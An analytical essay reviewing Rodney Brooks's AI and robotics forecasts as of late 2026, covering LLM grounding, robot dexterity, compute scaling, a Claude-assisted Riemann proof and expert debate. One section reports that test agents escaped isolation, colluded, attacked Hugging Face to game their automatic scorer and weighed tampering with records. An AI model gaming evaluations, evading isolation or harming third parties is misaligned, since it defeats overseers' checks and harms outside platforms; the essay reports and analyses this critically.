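Brooks had predicted people on Mars using supplies already landed there NET 2032, and a permanent colony NET 2036. In July he called both dates "wildly optimistic", though he expects to mark them as "not wrong" when those years come. He also described his NET dates for household robots, 2030 and 2035, as "in real danger" because no laboratory had demonstrated one. A robot that arrives late can't prove a NET prediction wrong, so he seems to treat the dates as rough expectations as well as lower limits, which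 would explain how he can call himself too optimistic.

"No earlier than" (NET) dates suited Brooks's dispute in 2018 because his opponents expected things to happen sooner than he did. SpaceX had promised to land cargo on Mars by 2022, and Brooks predicted that this would happen no earlier than 2026. By January 2026, SpaceX had missed the last launch window that could have proved him wrong.

Another difficulty is who decides whether a predicted event has happened. In January 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing", for developments that seem to have arrived earlier than he predicted but fall short of what people had promised. His main example is Waymo, Google's driverless taxi service. In July 2026 he listed three groups of people who keep the cars running: agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who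 go out to shut car doors. He had good evidence that this help matters, because during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 so many cars requested confirmation from staff at dark signals that they blocked junctions.

But the category lets the forecaster tighten the definition after the event. In the Hacker News discussion *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one reader found Brooks "too self-congratulatory" about Waymo and thought his bar was "so broad and ambiguous" that probably nothing the company did would clear it. Another wanted the predictions on an independent forecasting platform such as Metaculus. Brooks has since loosened one test in his opponents' favour. He now counts taxis with remote helpers as driverless when judging his forecast that fifty big American cities would not have driverless services before 2028, and he still expects to be right. An outside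 record would also help with small discrepancies, such as his July table giving NET 2021 for the first driverless taxi service when the 2018 original has NET 2022.

Brooks had also predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would capture the field's attention. He gave himself credit for the date, which he called lucky, and for saying that researchers would already have published the key idea. *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper behind LLMs, had appeared in June 2017. He admitted that he had "no idea it would be LLMs", and at the start of 2023 he was still guessing that the next big thing would combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. But LLMs are deep-learning systems, and Brooks himself described them as built on the same sort of networks with many more layers. His date was about right, but the advance came from deep learning, which he had expected to give way.

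### Large language models

Brooks's objection to LLMs is a version of his 2014 objection to the network that recognised cats. In January 2026 he wrote that an LLM learns how likely each word is to come next, rather than facts about the world, and so produces something that sounds like an answer. When he first used ChatGPT, he asked it how to adapt a program to Apple's new chips. It gave him detailed instructions to call system functions that had plausible names but did not exist. The symbol grounding problem comes up again in a Newsweek interview reproduced in Robust AI's *The Myth Buster*, where he called LLMs "bullshitters until we can ground them in reality".

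His remedy is for engineers to surround the models with mechanisms that check and limit what they do, or "box them in". He gave Google's Gemini as an example because it attaches links that a reader can check. He also praised specialised coding assistants for "real progress" in a narrow field. In 2017 he had written that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first course.

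Brooks now thinks it is essential to box in LLMs, which is a kind of control. He wrote that they "can not be simply released into the wild", and he expects the "arms races" of the next decade to be over the mechanisms that contain them. He has in mind models that invent legal precedents, not models that pursue their own goals. Still, in 2014 he saw nothing in AI that called for containment, and limiting what a model can do could help with either problem.

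Brooks continued to expect little from the wider effects of LLMs. The Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quoted his warning that another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner". A year later, in a passage Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reproduced, he wrote that the world was "not on the verge" of eliminating coding as a job or of replacing scientists with AI programs. No winter had come by January 2026, when Brooks thought popular hype was at its peak and the craziest he had seen in fifty years.

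### The case against humanoid hands

On 26 March 2025 Brooks made five predictions for the years to 2036, which he later posted as *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. One was about boxing in LLMs. He also predicted that new kinds of artificial neuron would attract research but yield no clear winner, that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox would matter to driverless taxis in the United States, and that successful quantum computers would simulate physical systems. The fifth prediction was that the dexterity of robots in use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands". Unlike a NET date with no deadline, all five can be proved wrong by a fixed year, although people may disagree about whether rob dexterity is still "pathetic".

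He argued the point about hands at length that September, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. According to his January 2026 summary, companies building humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing from it. He was confident of both claims for at least ten years. He also suggested, with less confidence, that learning might be the wrong approach altogether.

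Brooks's reasoning depends on a distinction he drew in 1991. A robot is situated if it responds to the world as it is at that moment, and embodied if its body's forces and movements are part of what it must handle. A robot with a moving face that holds a conversation is situated but hardly embodied. One that closes a heavy door quietly, or steadies a person about to fall, must be both. Brooks thinks that current training treats the body as a nuisance to cancel out, which turns robots into "just apps with legs and arms". People can pick up an object they can't see, or handle several small things in one hand, but he had seen no robot company show anything similar.

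Suction grippers are the exception that helps explain his argument. A soft cup changes shape to fit whatever it touches, so the robot only has to choose where to place it. Cameras may therefore supply enough data to train such a gripper. A hand with fingers, by contrast, has to keep adjusting its grip as the object shifts.

Brooks also considers walking humanoids dangerous, because they can fall on people. An article on Robust AI's website reports that he would not go within three feet of one. Makers can reduce the danger by building lighter robots, but a light robot can't hold up an elderly person, which is one of the main jobs companies intend for humanoids. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*, reports that Brooks called Elon Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

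Brooks has a stake in the question because he co-founded Robust AI, which makes robots that work alongside people in warehouses and factories (Winn, 2026, *Helping robots fit into the human workplace*). To his credit, he included in the January scorecard a rebuttal by Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid company Agility Robotics. Hurst wrote that Agility's robot had moved more than 140,000 storage boxes for paying customers and could recharge itself and get up after a fall. Brooks had doubted that humanoids in general could do these things. But Hurst agreed that human-like dexterity was a long way off and thought that humanoids would not enter homes for a decade or more.

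### The essays of August and November 2026

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published on 1 August 2026, Brooks argued that technology forecasts go wrong because people see a result on one time scale and expect the others to keep pace. A research idea, he wrote, takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid demonstration, and sometimes far longer. Hype can build up within months. Widespread use takes another twenty years or more, even for software, and reshaping the world's economy takes over fifty.

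In his August essay, Brooks criticised promises that LLMs and humanoids would soon replace most human labour. He did not mention malevolent or misaligned AI, and the time scales would not settle whether such AI is a threat. A technology must spread through thousands of businesses before it transforms an economy, but a dangerous system could do harm from a few data centres.

Brooks returned to the limits of current methods in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (8 November 2026), which compares them to steam power. Steam pumps were draining coal mines from 1712, and over the next two centuries improved engines moved into factories, ships, railways and power stations. Then steam stopped being the best answer to new problems, such as powering cars, and it was no use for aeroplanes. Brooks thinks the same may happen to neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a program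 learns from rewards. He credits them with "tremendous success after success" but expects something to replace them eventually. He writes that we do not know when they will run out or how far they can go before then.

He had expressed similar doubt in 2015, when he wrote that nobody knew whether deep learning would "reach a fatal dead end". The open question changed from whether deep learning could learn how the parts of a baby fit together to whether, by 2026, the same family of methods could keep driving progress across science. His list of what machines lack has changed much less. In January 2026 he still considered LLMs ungrounded and robots clumsy, and thought it would take a good deal more work to make an agent that talks as if it understands people's emotions and expectations.

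The steam comparison gives little support to Brooks's 2014 advice to stop worrying, because by his own account steam "transformed the world again and again for around two hundred years" before it was superseded. He concludes from the comparison that researchers should start work on the successors to neural networks now, while neural networks are still dominant, because new methods take decades to become practical.

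## How the post's claims stand in December 2026

### Concepts and consequences

Brooks wrote in 2014 that deep learning did little to help a machine work out what followed from something it knew, or what would follow if that were false. Mathematics is largely this kind of reasoning. A proof is a chain of consequences, and many proofs begin by supposing that the statement being proved is false.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge said he discovered it working with Claude, Anthropic's LLM. The hypothesis is that, apart from some trivial cases, a function that encodes the prime numbers equals zero only at points on a single line. If so, there is a very tight limit on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected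 value.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis itself and not an easier statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted it.

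Armstrong and Sotala had chosen this problem as their example of one that needs insight. Alpöge took part, so the insight was not all Claude's. Even so, Brooks was wrong about consequences, because a deep-learning system helped find a very long chain of them that had eluded mathematicians since 1859.

Brooks's complaint that a machine cannot explain how it knows something has held up better. Alpöge published a four-page note and the code, but no paper setting out the argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they looked forward to work that would help explain the new ideas. So mathematicians had a complete justification of the result before they had an explanation they could follow.

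Models are much less dependable with images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text.

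Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks. Only eight of the 544 questions test reasoning about causes and hypothetical cases, too few to be strong evidence on that part of Brooks's claim. But *HumanSightBench* (2026) gives similar evidence on vision. It contains 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, and the best of eight models answered 65.6% of them correctly even with three tries at each. The researchers caution that a wrong answer doesn't show what caused the error.

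The gap between people and AI models has closed on at least one text-only test. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions about space, time and social situations, including some trick questions. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The test's makers have crossed out their statement that people outperform every model they tested.

Brooks's doubts about "catness" hold up better for sight than for language. Today's models can reason at length about how cats differ from salamanders, but they still can't reliably interpret what a camera shows.

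### Goals without malice

Brooks also wrote that deep learning did not give a machine "intent" or "wants", and he dismissed only the danger of AI that intends to harm people. An incident in July 2026 bears on both points. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents, models that take a series of actions to complete a task, on computer security problems. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

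Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's premises examining the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, though OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report.

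Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. It seems they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked rather than to steal answers. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but would give the group useful information.

The agents had no hands, and this account does not require them to have hated people. It is close to Russell's warning about a capable system pursuing a badly chosen objective. The agents' task was to pass, and many could not do so honestly. Brooks was therefore wrong to treat malevolence as the thing to worry about, at least for harm on this scale.

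The incident also weakens his 2017 reply to the paper-clip story, which relied on a clever machine understanding the harm it did. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they believed the group's research into cheating would be widely useful, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

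It is harder to say whether the agents had intentions in Brooks's sense. They pursued an aim for days and changed their methods when one failed, which is much more than a Roomba does when it circles a patch of dirt. But the aim came from the task. Activity around Hugging Face dropped sharply once many of the runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and the search had turned up little about the scoring. That looks more like a very persistent attempt to finish an assignment than a lasting want.

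The investigators relied partly on the text that models produce while reasoning, which is useful evidence of why an agent did something but may leave out part of the cause. In the cases they saw, agents that considered tampering with their own records reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, never about fooling people. The attack shows that agents can do goal-directed harm without ill will, but not that they would fight people for control or that they could win.

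### Computing power and better methods

Brooks thought that more computation was unlikely to produce machines that understood the world. To measure how much computation has contributed, researchers compare how much computing old and new methods need to reach the same score. A new method that needs half as much counts as a twofold gain, equivalent to doubling the computing power.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied this approach to 809 LLMs released between October 2022 and March 2025. Over that period, the computing used to train the best models grew about 5,000-fold, and improvements in method shared across the field were worth another factor of 7.5, for a combined factor of 37,500. Each tenfold increase raises performance by a similar amount, so the fair way to compare the two contributions is by their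 logarithms, which are 3.7 for computing and 0.9 for method. By that measure, computing accounts for about four-fifths of the total. In their fuller analysis, which also allows for differences between companies and between individual models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to computing.

Better methods mattered more for small models. Among the main developers, the computation needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell by a factor of 50.

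In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that computing had grown by seven orders of magnitude in about a decade, while better methods had contributed more than four. They then removed individual innovations from a small model to measure their effects, but could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seemed to come from the Transformer, the network design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Its advantage over the older design they tested was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one, so it was more useful to those who could afford bigger computers.

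These figures are rough. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude, and argues that much of the progress credited to better algorithms may come from better data. He guesses that the computing needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, but gives a range of twofold to 50-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives central estimates of fourfold and fivefold, and one of its ranges extends down to no improvement.

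The balance may also have shifted since March 2025, when Mertens and colleagues' data end. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5 because it focused on further training a smaller model. It also reports that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some tests.

Progress has since accelerated. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's record of how well 13 of its models predict unseen computer code before any specialised training. The prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The error figures alone are not enough to determine how much of the faster decline came from larger computers.

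Brooks was right that computing alone would not be enough, since the Transformer and reasoning models were new ideas. But he badly underestimated how much computing would contribute. His comparison with the perching glider suggested that engineers would first need a mathematical understanding of the problem. In AI, a few general methods and an enormous increase in computing achieved a great deal without a comparable theory of intelligence.

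### Robots and hands

Brooks wrote in 2014 that "no one is really trying" to connect broad knowledge to robots. Many companies are now trying. One common approach is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary words into movements. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) describe an "astonishing ability" of general-purpose AI models to run robots. They cite a projection that makers will ship about 82,000 humanoids in 2026, up from some 2,500 in 2024.

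Most working robots are still much closer to those Brooks described. Around five million industrial robots are in use, and most robots at work perform a single repetitive job, such as spray-painting cars. Rachman and colleagues call the more versatile machines "glitchy" and write that mechanical hands are far less dexterous than human ones. A strong wind can unbalance even an advanced humanoid.

It is harder for a robot to work reliably than to perform well in a demonstration. In an example from Rachman and colleagues, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

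Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, expects robots to be part of daily life in five to ten years. Three years ago Tan would have said "Probably not in my lifetime", and a year later perhaps ten years. Tan works for a company developing such robots, so the estimate may be hopeful, but five to ten years from now is 2031 to 2036, which falls inside the range Brooks gave in 2018 for dexterous hands.

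Brooks's judgement that dexterity is very hard has held up well. But it is less reassuring about AI than he supposed, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked entirely through software.

### Simulating a worm

Brooks's first test for brain simulation was a simulated worm that showed all of a real worm's normal behaviours. The obvious candidate is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. In 2024 a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence linked a simulated nervous system to a simulated body. The simulated worm wriggled towards food, which is one of the real worm's many behaviours.

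The test now matters less than Brooks thought, because LLMs reached their present abilities without copying any animal's brain. Even if his doubts about brain simulation were entirely right, they would be little evidence of when human-level AI will arrive.

The debate over whether AI is a threat still includes the idea that AI can borrow from the brain. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview published in October 2026, Cerf (2026) asked Jordan about Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. In Jordan's summary, Hinton believes that researchers have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon, then make many copies that pool what they learn. Jordan, whom Brooks cited in 2014, finds none of these steps credible.

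### Centuries, lizards and Musk's ten years

Brooks predicted that malevolent AI was most likely "centuries" away. An early arrival could refute this, but it can't be confirmed for a very long time. By December 2026, nobody had shown an AI that understands people deeply, wants to harm them and can outwit them. That is consistent with Brooks's forecast, but also with any other forecast that puts such a machine after 2026.

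Brooks's prediction about lizard-level intentionality is easier to test in principle because it has a date, 2044. If a lizard's intentionality means pursuing an aim through obstacles, software agents reached that level about 18 years early. If it means staying alive in a body, finding food and avoiding predators, no agent described here comes close. Brooks did not say which he meant. The first reading fits his willingness to credit a Roomba with some volition, and on that reading he was much too pessimistic.

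Musk's forecast of "something seriously dangerous" had a ten-year limit, which ran out 20 months before the attack on Hugging Face. If the attack counts as seriously dangerous, his forecast came true slightly late, and if it is too small to count, the forecast has been wrong so far. He could claim success only by pointing to some lesser harm before the deadline, which would be a poor match for the existential threat he had described.

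Other people's recent forecasts have mostly erred in Brooks's direction, by expecting too little of AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude helped to find, came less than two years later. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. The heads of AI companies were generally slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

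Todd was scoring his own predictions as well as other people's, and much of the comparison rests on test scores and company revenue, which are easier to measure than general intelligence. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment, which fits Brooks's view that new technology spreads slowly. But the mathematics results cast doubt on his argument that AI is far off because it needs a missing insight, since experts thought such insights were decades away and they came within two years.

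### What experts disagree about now

Some people close to the subject are far more alarmed than Brooks was. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 and warned of an existential threat from AI. Cerf told Jordan that Hinton and Bengio have amplified such warnings. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

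Jordan thinks such talk belongs to science fiction and does harm when it dominates public debate. He blamed the attack on "bad engineering practices," telling Cerf that OpenAI had run "rather stupid experiments" that let the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them. He said chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and teaches at Stanford, is equally dismissive of the idea that AI will cause human extinction. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he called it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems would come alive, realise they were being exploited and wipe out humanity. He does worry about nearer-term risks, including cybersecurity. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite,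 though he doesn't think the comparison applies to agents.

Kaplan's answer has the same weakness as Brooks's post. It rebuts the fear of machines that wake up and resent people, but the agents in July did harm without doing either. Jordan's reply is better, because careful engineering might well have prevented the attack. But calling the attack an engineering failure doesn't make it less dangerous. Engineers would have to prevent such failures in much more capable systems too, and Jordan complains that the companies building them lack the necessary discipline.
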